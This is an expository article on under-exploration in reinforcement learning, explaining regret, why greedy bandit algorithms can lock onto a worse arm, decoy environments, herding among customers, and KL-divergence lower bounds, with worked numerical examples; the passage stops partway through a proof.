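# Under-exploration in reinforcement learning: why stopping exploration too early fails, and the worst-case examples that show it

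## Exploration, exploitation and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action turned out, but it is not told which action would have been best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* treats this as the main difference from supervised learning, where a program trains on questions that come with their correct answers.

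Every action therefore earns a reward and produces evidence about itself. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on the data so far. Exploration means choosing another action to learn more about it. Under-exploration means testing an action too few times to tell whether it is better than the one the agent is exploiting. An agent that under-explores can settle on an inferior action and never gather the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

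### The bandit problem

The simplest setting where this can happen is the multi-armed bandit. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how mice, and then people, learn to choose between two options with uncertain pay-offs. The people played a machine with two levers, each of which paid out at random with odds they did not know. Slot machines were called "one-armed bandits", so this machine became the "two-armed bandit". William R. Thompson had already posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, because he objected to trials that do not adjust who gets which treatment as the results come in.

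Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid $0, $10, $0, $0 and $10, an average of $4. The right lever paid $10 and then nothing four times, an average of $2. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but ten results are little evidence. Suppose the player knows that one lever pays $10 on 40% of pulls and the other on 20%, but not which is which. These results are then about 2.7 times as likely if the left lever is the better one. A player who initially thought either lever equally likely to be better should still give the right lever a 27% chance.

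Each available action is called an arm, and each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent does not know. A bandit is a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses an arm and sees only that arm's reward. An arm's gap, written Δ, is how far its average reward falls below the best arm's. In the example, the good lever averages $4 a pull and the bad one $2, so the bad lever has a gap of $2. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds the agent will play. Many of the later examples use Bernoulli arms, which pay 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is its probability of paying 1.

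Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

R(T) = T × (average reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the agent)

Both terms are expectations, so luck in the payoffs does not affect regret. A player who pulls only the good lever has no regret in this sense, even if they never win.

The same quantity has a second form, and most of the later arguments use it. In any single round the expected loss is the gap of the arm the agent plays, which is zero for the best arm. Adding up these losses arm by arm, instead of round by round, gives

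R(T) = sum over arms a of Δ(a) × E[N(a)]

where E[N(a)] is the expected number of times the agent plays arm a in T rounds. The count needs an expectation because the agent's choices depend on rewards that are themselves random. Take three Bernoulli arms with averages 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, a horizon of 1,000, and an agent that on average plays them 900, 80 and 20 times. The regret is 0 × 900 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 14. The definition agrees: the best arm alone would earn 600 on average, and the agent earns 540 + 40 + 6 = 586.

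The expected number of times an agent plays the worse arm doesn't show how much its runs differ. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the horizon is 10,000 plays. In nine runs out of ten the agent finds the better arm at once, but in the tenth it plays the worse arm to the end. It plays the worse arm 1,000 times on average, so its expected regret is 100, although its regret is 0 in nine of the runs and 1,000 in the other.

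### Linear and sublinear regret

If that agent plays 20,000 rounds instead of 10,000, its regret doubles to 200. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear, and the loss per round, here 0.01, never shrinks. Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, which means the agent ends up playing the best arm almost all the time.

Linear regret counts as failure because an agent can get it without learning anything. Flipping a coin between the two arms adds 0.05 regret per round on average, and always playing the worse arm adds 0.1. No rule can do worse than linear, since no round can add more than the largest gap. The agent that gets stuck in one run out of ten averages only 0.01 per round, but its regret still grows linearly. Linear regret is also avoidable. For Bernoulli arms, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that some rules keep worst-case regret to the order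 of √T, and that no rule can improve on that rate.

Sublinear regret has at least two limits as a standard. First, it describes performance over long horizons, and an agent that meets it can do worse over short ones. An agent with regret of exactly √T loses 1,000 over a million rounds, while the agent that gets stuck in one run out of ten loses 10,000. Over 100 rounds, the first loses 10 and the second loses 1. Second, the standard doesn't account for the size of a linear loss, which can be small. An agent that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance and stays there has linear regret. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in many applications, such an agent may be preferable to one that is certain to reach the optimum but learns slowly.

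Regret counts mistakes whenever they occur, including the reward lost by exploring. An agent could instead be judged only by the arm it ends on, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that people want to use a bandit algorithm's choices from the start, without a long wait for it to converge.

Regret depends on the environment as well as the rule. The rule "always pull the left lever" has zero regret where the left lever is better and linear regret where the right one is better. Saying that a rule often fails is therefore different from saying that every rule of its kind fails somewhere. The first claim is about how frequently runs go wrong in a given environment. The second means only that each such rule has linear regret in at least one environment, which may be an unusual one. A good rule is usually required to have sublinear regret in every environment of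 a stated class, such as all two-armed Bernoulli bandits.

### Partial feedback

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares a news website with an investor. The website shows a visitor one headline and sees whether the visitor clicks, but it never finds out whether another headline would have done better. The investor buys one stock each morning and can read in the evening how every other stock moved. The website's situation is the one that defines a bandit, and it goes by the name of partial feedback or bandit feedback. (Slivkins keeps "partial feedback" for cases in between, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that a lower price would have worked too. Here the term means that the agent sees only the reward of the arm it plays.)

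The investor has no need to explore. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, observe that if every reward were visible in each round, always playing the apparent best would be ordinary estimation from independent samples. If the agent sees the rewards of both the arms with averages 0.6 and 0.5 in every round, then after t rounds it has t samples of each, whichever arms it has played. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its true value, limits the chance that the worse arm looks at least as good to exp(−tΔ²/2), which is 0.61 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 1,000. Summing these bounds over all rounds gives at most about 200 expected plays of the worse arm, so the regret is at most about 20 however many rounds are played.

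This argument fails at its first step when the agent can't observe the reward of the unplayed arm, because an arm then gains samples only when the agent plays it. If a few unlucky draws give the better arm a low average and the agent stops playing it, that average stays low for the rest of the run.

Full feedback makes exploration unnecessary only if the actions' average payoffs do not change. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that playing the action that looks best so far is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. He also shows that an opponent who sets the payoffs can defeat this rule, and any other that does not randomise, by giving 0 to whichever action the rule is about to choose and 1 to the others. The rule then earns nothing, while the best single action earns at least half the maximum. Partial feedback does harm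 only if one arm's rewards carry no information about another's. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of two Bernoulli arms whose averages always add up to 1. An agent that finds an average of 0.3 on the first arm can conclude that the second has 0.7 without ever playing it. Most of the examples in the following sections have no such link between the arms.

### How exploration ends

An explore-then-commit rule tests the options for a time set in advance, then plays the apparent winner for the rest of the horizon. For example, a company testing where to put its "buy it now" button might show each of two page layouts to 10,000 visitors and then keep the one that sold more. If 5% of visitors buy with one layout and 4% with the other, the regret from the test is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lost sales. If the rates are 5% and 1%, the regret is 400 lost sales, and the better layout would have been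 clear long before the test ended. The length of the test is hard to choose. According to *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), any amount of testing that does not grow with the horizon leads to linear regret on some Bernoulli bandit.

A stopping rule instead ends exploration once the data pass a test. A common version keeps a confidence interval around each arm's observed average, a range that very probably contains the arm's true average, and drops an arm once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays. Testing therefore lasts longer when the arms' true averages are closer together, unlike the trial of the two page layouts, which had a fixed length.

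Exploration can also end without anyone planning it. The greedy algorithm, which always plays the arm that looks best so far, has no instruction to stop exploring, but it can abandon the best arm after a single bad draw. A learning system that starts by choosing almost at random and becomes more deterministic as it trains may also stop exploring without a planned end.

Never stopping exploration can also lead to linear regret. The ε-greedy rule picks an arm at random in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise plays the arm that looks best so far. With ε fixed at 0.1 and the two arms from before, it plays the worse arm in one round in twenty forever, which adds an average of 0.005 to the regret per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Foster and Rakhlin show that the rule achieves sublinear regret, of order T^(2/3), if ε is smaller for longer horizons.

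### Actions that change the situation

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also affects what the agent can do next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Taking an action in a state brings a reward and moves the agent to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In many problems the agent starts again after a certain number of steps, and each run is called an episode. Regret then measures, episode by episode, how far the agent falls short of the best policy. When there is no natural end, theorists usually weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.35 of an immediate one, and the weights of all steps add up to 10. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest reading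 γ as an interest rate or as the probability of living another step. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

In an MDP, an agent has to test each action separately in each state. An agent that turns left at one junction of a maze learns nothing about turning left at another, so a maze with 50 junctions and three possible turns at each has 150 state-action pairs to test. The value of a pair includes both the immediate reward and the rewards that follow. The classical convergence proofs for Q-learning and SARSA, two algorithms that estimate these values, therefore assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, a condition that ε-greedy exploration enforces, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes. But the agent can test a pair only when it is in the right state, and getting there may take a long run of correct moves. Only a simulator that lets the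 agent sample any state-action pair at will removes this obstacle, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats that case as a separate problem with no need for exploration.

The player with ten pulls left has no simulator and sees only the result of the lever they pull. If they keep pulling the left lever, the right one's record stays at one win in five, and they learn nothing more about it unless they already know that one lever pays on 40% of pulls and the other on 20%, but not which is which. Finding out whether that record was bad luck may not be worthwhile with ten pulls left, but it almost certainly is with ten thousand. An agent in a maze faces the same choice, except that the untried option may be many steps away. What must an agent have seen before it can stop exploring?

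## How a greedy agent gets stuck on a worse action

Foster and Rakhlin give a two-armed problem on which the greedy algorithm can fail after trying each arm once. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is higher by 1/4. With probability 1/4, the first draw from the better arm is 0. Its average is then 0 and the other arm's is 1/2, so the agent plays the worse arm. The worse arm's average stays at 1/2 however often it is played, so the agent never goes back to the better arm and loses 1/4 on average in every remaining round.

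A quarter of runs go wrong in this way, and each has a regret of 1/4 per round. This adds about T/16 to the expected regret over T rounds, or about 100 over 1,600 rounds and 1,000 over 16,000.

The agent can still get stuck after a first draw of 1. If the better arm gives 1, 0 and 0, its average drops to 1/3 and the agent leaves it for good. We can find the probability of getting stuck by keeping a score that goes up by one when the better arm gives 1 and down by one when it gives 0. The arm's average is below 1/2 exactly when the score is negative. The score rises with probability 3/4 and falls with probability 1/4, so by the standard gambler's ruin result, its chance of ever going negative is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. If the agent breaks ties at random, it therefore gets stuck in a third of all runs, and its expected regret is about T/12. About 94% of these failures happen within the first five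 plays of the better arm.

### Why only one kind of mistake lasts

If the random arm instead pays 1 with probability 1/4, the steady arm is better. In a quarter of runs the random arm pays 1 on its first draw, so the agent overrates it and plays it again. But the score now drifts downwards and is certain to go negative, after an average of two plays of the random arm across all runs. The total expected regret is 1/2, whether the horizon is a hundred rounds or a million.

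An agent that overrates an arm plays it and finds out, whereas an underrated arm gets no more data.

The chance of getting stuck can be small enough to escape notice. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two Bernoulli arms whose mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. In 81% of runs, the better arm gives a reward of 1 at the start and the worse arm gives 0, so the greedy agent has no regret after the opening plays. In at least 1% of runs, these rewards are reversed and the agent never returns to the better arm. Over 10,000 rounds, such a run has a regret of about 8,000, which adds 80 to the expected regret. Someone who tested the algorithm on twenty runs would probably see no failure.

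### Starting with more data

A natural remedy is to try each arm more than once before acting greedily. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how much this helps. In its model, customers choose one after another between two products. Each customer reads all earlier reviews, buys whichever product looks better, and leaves a review. Nobody buys a product to inform later customers, so the customers together act as a greedy algorithm. Each product has N0 reviews before the first customer arrives.

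Most obviously, a greedy agent can fail because all N0 starting samples of the better arm are 0. If that arm's true average is 0.6 and N0 is 10, this happens with probability 0.4^10, about one in 10,000. Banihashem and colleagues proved that failure is far more common than this. If the gap between the two arms' true averages is smaller than about 1/√N0, and neither average is close to 0 or 1, the chance that the better arm is never chosen after the starting samples is at least a constant times 1/√N0. Quadrupling the starting data only halves this lower bound.

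The proof uses a threshold about 1/√N0 below the worse arm's true average. If the better arm's average after N0 samples lands below this threshold, and the worse arm's running average never falls to it, the greedy agent always picks the worse arm and never updates its estimate of the better one. An average of N0 samples normally misses its true value by about 1/√N0, so the better arm's average can easily land below the threshold. Increasing N0 does not make this rarer as long as the gap between the arms is no more than about 1/√N0. The chance that the worse arm's running average never falls to the threshold is at least proportional to the threshold's distance from that arm's true average, which is about 1/√N0. The two arms' draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance of getting stuck is at least proportional to 1/√N0.

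The true chance can be much higher than this minimum. If the averages behave like normally distributed variables, the chance that the agent never returns to the better arm is roughly

[1 − Φ(Δ√(N0/2)/σ)]²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For arms with averages of 0.52 and 0.50, this gives about 20% with 25 samples per arm, 15% with 100, 8% with 400 and 2% with 1,600. When the gap is tiny the chance is close to 25%, however much data the agent starts with. Starting data protects a greedy agent only when there is nearly enough of it to tell the arms apart without any further play, and that takes a number of samples on the order of 1/Δ², or 2,500 in this example.

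### Why confidence has to grow with the horizon

Banihashem and colleagues also studied agents that allow for uncertainty. After n plays of an arm, these agents form a confidence interval that extends √(η/n) on either side of the arm's observed average, where η sets the width. With η = 2, the interval contains the true average at least 96% of the time. Each agent may rate an arm anywhere inside its interval, and plays the arm with the higher rating. A greedy agent uses the middle of the interval, an optimist the top and a pessimist the bottom. The definition also includes agents that choose at random whenever the intervals overlap.

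For every behaviour of this kind, the chance that the agents never choose the better arm is at least e^(−cη) for some constant c. This bound assumes enough starting data for the intervals to fit between 0 and 1, and a slightly weaker version covers smaller amounts. The bound allows failure to become exponentially rarer as the intervals widen, but for any fixed η the chance of failure has a fixed minimum, so regret grows linearly. Pessimism doesn't help at any strength, because a pessimistic agent lowers its estimate of the less tested arm even further, and pessimistic agents fail about as often as greedy ones.

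Optimistic agents come close to the limit, with regret of at most about T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η/Δ, where Ω(η) again stands for a constant times η. The first term is the regret from runs where the agent gets stuck, and the second is the regret from testing the worse arm. A stuck agent's loss is proportional to the number of rounds left, so the chance of getting stuck has to shrink like 1/T to keep the first term from growing. That chance falls exponentially in η, so η has to grow like log T. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that rates each arm at the top of its confidence interval, uses an η of this size.

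*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) analyses a simpler variant with the same trade-off, in which the agent adds imaginary results to each arm's record and then acts greedily on the combined record. Suppose the arm that always pays 1/2 and the arm that pays 1 with probability 3/4 each start with k imaginary successes in k imaginary trials. The worse arm's combined average starts near 1 and sinks towards 1/2 as the agent plays it. The agent now drops the better arm for good only if that arm's real failures at some point outnumber its real successes by k, which happens with probability (1/3)^k.

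| Imaginary successes per arm | Chance of getting stuck | Expected loss from getting stuck, 1,000 rounds | Expected loss from getting stuck, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 83 | 83,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 243 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 1 in 1.6 million | under 0.001 | 0.2 |

The imaginary successes also raise the worse arm's rating. The agent has to play that arm about k times to bring its rating below 3/4, which loses roughly k/4 in reward. Five imaginary successes are enough for 1,000 rounds, with a total loss of 2 or 3, but over a million rounds the loss is about 1,000. Thirteen reduce the million-round loss to 3 or 4. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon requires about six more. Zhou and colleagues find the same two sources of loss for any number of Bernoulli arms. As the imaginary record grows, the loss from settling on a worse arm shrinks exponentially and the loss from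 testing rises.

Only some customers need to be optimistic, because the optimists supply data on the better product and the others follow it. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, if a random fraction q of customers are optimists, the testing term grows from η/Δ to η/(qΔ) and the loss from getting stuck keeps its form. With one optimist in twenty, the loss from testing is up to twenty times as large, even if the other nineteen are pessimists.

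All of this concerns one family of behaviours. The next section gives lower bounds that hold for every algorithm.

### Decoys

In the problems so far, one arm's rewards carry no information about another's. But agents often know how the arms are related. For example, a shop may know that sales fall as the price rises. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determined exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy agent from getting stuck on a worse arm.

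In this set-up, the agent has a list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every arm. One function on the list is true. In every round, the agent finds the function that best fits all its data by least squares and plays that function's best arm. A decoy is a false function on the list whose best arm is worse than the truly best arm, but which gives that worse arm its true average. An agent that keeps playing that arm sees rewards that match the decoy's prediction. A decoy is one kind of alternative environment, meaning an environment that looks the same on the data the agent gathers but has a different best action.

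Suppose the true averages of two arms are (0.5, 0.75), and the only other function on the list is (0.5, 0.25). The second function is a decoy, because its best arm is the first one and both functions give that arm 0.5. Slivkins and colleagues use rewards with normally distributed noise of variance 1, so a single draw from the second arm falls below 0.5 about 40% of the time. When it does, it is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so the decoy fits better and the agent plays the first arm. Draws from the first arm fit both functions equally well, so the agent never switches back, and its expected regret is at least about 0.1 per round.

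If the decoy is (0.6, 0.25) instead, a low draw from the second arm still sends the agent to the first arm. But the first arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and the decoy predicts 0.6, so evidence against the decoy builds up as the agent plays. If the low draw was 0, the true function fits better again after about 50 plays on average, and the agent goes back to the second arm.

Slivkins and colleagues call this second kind of problem self-identifiable, meaning that each worse arm can be ruled out as the best once its true average is known. This is the same as having no decoy. The problem from the previous section, with two arms whose averages always add up to 1, is an example, since an arm with an average of 0.4 can't be the better one.

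Their theorem states that, for finite lists, a greedy agent has sublinear regret from any starting data if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. If it isn't, some starting data leads to linear regret, and that data can be as little as one sample of each arm.

The proof of failure again needs two independent events:

- The starting sample of every arm except the decoy arm lands close to the value that the decoy gives it.
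- The running average of the decoy arm stays close to its true value in every later round.

If both happen, the decoy fits the data best forever. "Close" means within half the smallest non-zero difference between the decoy's value for an arm and any other function's value for that arm. The first event has a positive probability because noise can push the starting samples that far. The running average also has a positive probability of never straying, because it settles down as data accumulates.

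Under self-identifiability, the greedy agent succeeds because it plays each worse arm only a limited number of times. Let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference between an arm's true average and the value that another function gives it, and let K be the number of arms. Once the agent has played a worse arm often enough to know its average to within Γ/2, any function that fits the data well must give that arm its true average. Self-identifiability means that any such function also gives some other arm a higher value, so the agent stops playing the worse arm. Regret is at most on the order of (K/Γ)² × log T, plus the length of the starting phase. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, Γ is 0.1 and (K/Γ)² is 400. If the two values were 0.50 and 0.51, it would be 40,000, so success can be very slow.

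The failure result has a similar weakness, because it only guarantees that the agent gets stuck with probability at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), which can be tiny. This is enough to make expected regret linear, but it doesn't show that a typical run goes wrong.

The theorem determines whether the greedy agent succeeds or fails in each environment on a list, not only whether it fails in at least one of them. The same list can contain environments of both kinds. If (0.5, 0.25) is the true function and (0.5, 0.75) is the other function, the greedy agent succeeds, because an average of 0.25 on the second arm rules out the other function.

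Slivkins and colleagues show that almost every problem has a decoy when rewards are linear in an arm's features, when similar arms have similar rewards, or when rewards are a polynomial in a single number. They round the possible values to a grid to keep the lists finite, and a partial version of the theorem handles infinite lists. In a linear example, each arm is a pair of signs, and its reward is the sum of two unknown weights with those signs. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the best arm is (+, +), with a reward of 0.8, and (+, −) has a reward of 0.4. Weights of 0.2 and −0.2 make (+, −) the best arm and give it the same reward of 0.4, so they form a decoy.

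A greedy agent can also get stuck when setting prices. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units at price p. The best price is 5, which brings in 25. If the shop estimates that it sells 12 − 1.5p units, its best price appears to be 4, where it expects to sell 6. It does sell 6, for revenue of 24, so its sales match the wrong estimate and it keeps charging 4. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) cites several proofs that greedy pricing converges to such an "uninformative price" with positive probability.

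Self-identifiable problems are also easy for other algorithms. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm achieves sublinear regret on them if it stops playing an arm once it knows, with high confidence, the arm's average reward and that the arm is not the best. Deliberate exploration therefore adds little on the problems where greedy succeeds. The same test extends to episodic reinforcement learning, with policies in place of arms. There, a decoy is a model of the environment that correctly predicts what the agent observes when it follows the model's best policy, even though a better policy exists.

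### Agents who explore only for themselves

Customers who each choose only once have no reason to experiment, even if they reason perfectly. Banihashem and colleagues studied customers who share correct initial beliefs and always pick the product with the higher expected average. They proved that if those beliefs put product 1 ahead by 0.1, then with probability at least 0.1 nobody ever tries product 2.

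The proof uses the fact that product 1's expected lead stays the same on average as reviews come in. If we stop each run when somebody first picks product 2, or at the end if nobody does, the lead therefore still averages 0.1. In runs where somebody picks product 2, the lead at that moment is zero or less, so the runs where nobody does must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. Since the lead can never be more than 1, these must be at least a tenth of all runs. In some of them product 2 was better, and if the initial beliefs give every combination of averages some minimum likelihood, the expected regret is linear.

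Someone who makes several choices has a reason to experiment, because an early discovery improves the later choices. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether many such people, each exploring a little, would together explore enough. In their model, each agent sees all earlier results, then makes m choices in a row, planning them optimally for its own benefit. The intended applications include people who try a few prompts on an AI system and share what worked. An agent may value the sum of its rewards, the best one, the worst one, or some other function of them. Each play carries a small penalty, and agents may skip rounds.

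The agents still fail collectively. For any fixed m of at least 2, there is a positive probability that they play the better arm only a bounded number of times, and the expected regret is linear. This holds for two Bernoulli arms if the cost per play is small enough and each agent ignores the order of its rewards. For m = 2, it holds even if the order matters to the agents.

Individual exploration can stop too early, as in this example. Suppose agents make three choices each and initially rate arm 1 above arm 2. Their initial belief about arm 2 is equivalent to a record of one success and two failures, which gives an expected average of 1/3. If the first five plays of arm 2 all fail, the record becomes one success and seven failures. Even if the next agent tried arm 2 twice and succeeded both times, the record would be three successes in ten, or 0.3, still below the initial 1/3. So as long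 as arm 1's rating doesn't change, no results within a single agent's three choices could make arm 2 worth switching to, and nobody tries it again. An agent planning a hundred choices might have kept trying arm 2.

Longer episodes may help. The proven minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the episode length m grows, but how the actual chance behaves is an open question. Agents do succeed in some cases. If each arm's payoff is fixed and agents care only about their best reward, the first agent tries both arms and everyone learns which is better. If playing carries no penalty and agents cannot skip, those who care only about their best reward also learn, because after one success they have nothing more to gain and choose at random, which provides the needed exploration.

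### When greedy works

Exploration by accident is also behind the best-known successes of greedy algorithms. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical record, and the best arm depends on it. Bastani and colleagues study the case where each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with unknown weights for each arm. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires that for every direction u,

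λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ0 > 0

Here X is the list of features, the indicator 1{X·u ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a plane through the origin, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which is zero if those patients do not vary in some direction. The condition means that for any such plane, the patients on each side still vary in every direction.

With two treatments, a greedy agent splits patients by their features and gives each side a different treatment. Suppose each patient has a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each treatment's benefit is x times an unknown slope. Patients with positive x get the treatment with the higher estimated slope, and patients with negative x get the other one. Even if the agent badly underrates a treatment, half of the patients still receive it, and the estimate improves. Under covariate diversity and a condition that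 limits how many patients are nearly indifferent between the treatments, Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy regret grows only like log T, which is the best possible rate.

The condition fails when the model includes a constant term, which allows one treatment to be better than the other by the same amount for everybody. If the direction u points against the constant, no patients lie on its side, so the eigenvalue is zero. With only the constant term, the problem is the ordinary bandit. Without diversity, or with more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy agent finds the best policy with some probability.

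Noise in the contexts can provide the diversity. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lets an adversary choose the contexts, then adds a small random perturbation to each. The greedy algorithm's regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Slivkins and colleagues give the dependence on the noise size σ as √T/σ, so halving the noise doubles the bound. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) improves the rate to T^(1/3) for regret averaged over the agent's prior beliefs. It also shows that under such diversity the greedy algorithm almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

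These successes depend on the linear model as well as on the contexts. Slivkins and colleagues show that if each arm's contexts span every dimension, the rewards from any fixed policy determine all the weights, so there is no decoy. If we assume only that similar patients respond similarly, almost every problem has a decoy, because we can't learn about one group from the results of a distant one.

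Greedy agents do better in practical tests than this might suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which greedy had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Jedor and colleagues say greedy came second overall in the same comparison, extremely close to first.

An agent usually can't tell in advance whether its contexts are diverse enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and keeps checking whether each arm is getting varied enough data for its estimates to converge at the right rate. If an arm isn't, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring algorithm. Greedy-First has the same long-run guarantees as algorithms that explore from the start, but explores less on average.

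Greedy can also do well when a great many arms are nearly as good as the best. Jedor and colleagues bound its regret for K arms, of which N(ε) are within ε of the best:

R(T) ≤ T × exp(−N(ε)ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (sum of all the gaps)

The first term covers the possibility that all the near-best arms look bad. With ε = 0.1 and ten such arms, the exponential factor is 0.95 and the bound is useless. With 1,000 such arms, the factor is 0.007. A greedy agent leaves an arm when its average drops below another's, and with so many good arms, at least one will probably maintain a high average. The agent then settles on an arm that is almost as good as the best one, which it may never find.

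This bound gives sublinear regret only if ε shrinks as the horizon T grows and the number of near-best arms rises to compensate. If the number of arms stays fixed, one of the first two terms always grows in proportion to T. Jedor and colleagues take a very large pool of arms whose mean rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have the agent play greedily on roughly T^(3/5) of them, chosen at random. Regret is then of order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors.

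## Why every rule that explores too little fails in some environment

A greedy agent gets stuck because it relies too heavily on a few unlucky draws. Another rule might make better use of the same draws, so the greedy agent's failures don't prove that every rule needs to explore more. The proof for every rule uses only how often a rule plays each arm, regardless of how the rule makes its decisions.

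The failure is easiest to see when a rule never plays one of the arms. Suppose arm 1 has an average reward of 0.5, arm 2 has an average of 0.4, and the rule always plays arm 1. Its regret is zero. In an alternative environment, arm 2's average is 0.6 and everything else is the same. The rule gets the same rewards as before, so it still plays arm 1, and its regret grows by 0.1 each round.

A rule that only sometimes ignores arm 2 has the same weakness. Suppose that when arm 2's average is 0.4, the rule never plays it in 10% of runs. The probability of such a run depends only on arm 1's rewards and the rule's own random choices, so it is also 10% when arm 2's average is 0.6. This adds 0.01 to the expected regret per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. (Environments that react to the agent's history leave even more room for this, as a later section explains.)

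### Two worlds that differ in one arm

Most rules try every arm at least a few times, and the two environments then produce slightly different data. The difference can be measured in an example with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. Arm 1 has mean 0 in both environments, while arm 2 has mean −Δ in environment 1 and +Δ in environment 2. The gap between the arms is Δ in both environments, but the best arm changes from arm 1 to arm 2.

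Lattimore and Szepesvári give two conditions for a useful pair of worlds. Behaviour that is good in one world must be bad in the other, and the data a rule collects must not be enough to identify the world reliably. The conditions conflict because a larger Δ increases the reward lost to each mistake but also makes the worlds easier to distinguish.

### How much evidence a play provides

In the example of the two levers, the player's ten results were about 2.7 times as likely if the left lever was the better one. Such a likelihood ratio measures how strongly data favour one explanation over another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of this ratio when the data really come from the first of two distributions:

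KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. A lever that pays on 40% of pulls has a KL divergence of 0.105 per pull from one that pays on 20%. In the other direction the divergence is 0.092, so the order matters. Five pulls of each lever give a total of 0.98, and e^0.98 is about 2.7. This matches the player's actual ratio because the levers happened to pay out exactly as often as expected if the left one was better.

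For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared difference between their averages, divided by 2σ². Arm 2's averages in the two worlds are 2Δ apart, so with σ² = 1, each play of arm 2 adds an average of (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true world, or 0.02 when Δ = 0.1. A single reward is weak evidence of which world is the true one, because noise typically moves the log-likelihood ratio up or down by 0.2, ten times the average gain.

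The evidence from a whole run is harder to add up, since the rule chooses its plays in response to earlier rewards. But consider the probability of a complete record of arms and rewards. In each round, it includes a factor for the rule's choice and a factor for the reward. The rule sees only the record so far, so the first factor is the same in both worlds and cancels in the ratio. The second also cancels whenever the rule plays arm 1. Only the plays of arm 2 remain:

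KL(world 1, world 2) = E₁[N(2)] × 2Δ²

where E₁[N(2)] is the expected number of plays of arm 2 in world 1. This holds for every rule, including rules that choose at random. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, note that it also holds if the record ends at a moment that depends on the data, as when a stopping rule ends exploration.

### From evidence to errors

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which dates from 1979, turns KL divergence into a limit on how well anyone can tell two worlds apart. For any event A that the record may or may not show,

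P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ × exp(−KL(P, Q))

If A is the event that we choose world 2 based on the data, then P(A) is the probability of choosing wrongly in world 1, and Q(not A) is the probability of choosing wrongly in world 2. No way of reading the data makes both probabilities small unless the divergence between P and Q is large.

The proof has three steps:

- Each possible record adds its probability under P if it belongs to A and its probability under Q if it does not. The left side is therefore at least the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities over all records.
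- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum times the sum of the larger probabilities is at least (sum of √(PQ))². The larger probabilities add up to at most 2, so the smaller ones add up to at least half of this square.
- By Jensen's inequality, the sum of √(PQ) is at least exp(−KL/2), and squaring it gives exp(−KL).

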